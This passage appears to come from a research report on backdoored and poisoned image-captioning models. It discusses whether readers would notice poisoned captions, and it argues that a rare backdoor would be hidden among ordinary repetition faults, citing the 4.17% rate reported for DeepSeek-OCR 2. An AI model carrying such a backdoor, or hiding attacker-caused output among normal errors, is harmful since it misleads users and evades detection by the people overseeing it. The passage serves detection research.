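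All of these annotators knew they were looking for errors. Someone skimming search results is not looking for errors, and a blind person who relies on a caption cannot compare it with the photo. It is therefore uncertain how often people would notice poisoned captions in practice. Researchers could test this directly by hiding a few poisoned captions among ordinary ones, giving readers some other task, and recording which captions they report. Researchers should also ask readers what they think went wrong, since a reader who notices an odd caption may just assume that the model is bad.

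### Odd output in live systems

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of the experiments described so far, so the results can't show how common backdoors are in deployed captioning or chat systems. The figure of 100 in a million is only an assumption. The experiments also don't include a case in which someone discovered an unknown backdoor in a live system because its output looked strange.

*DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) gives some evidence of how often ordinary faults occur in live use. It reports repetition rates for a service that reads images and documents for DeepSeek's language models. The rate on users' images was 4.17%, down from 6.25% for the previous version. The developers used repetition as their main measure of quality because they had no correct transcripts of the images.

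At a rate of 4.17%, a million images would produce about 41,700 repetitive outputs. If a backdoor added 100 more, the provider would have little reason to suspect an attack, and the next update could change the total by thousands. To show that a backdoor was responsible, an investigator would have to find a trigger that reliably reproduces the fault and rule out a software error or a badly chosen generation setting. Tracing the trigger to poisoned training examples would be even stronger evidence.
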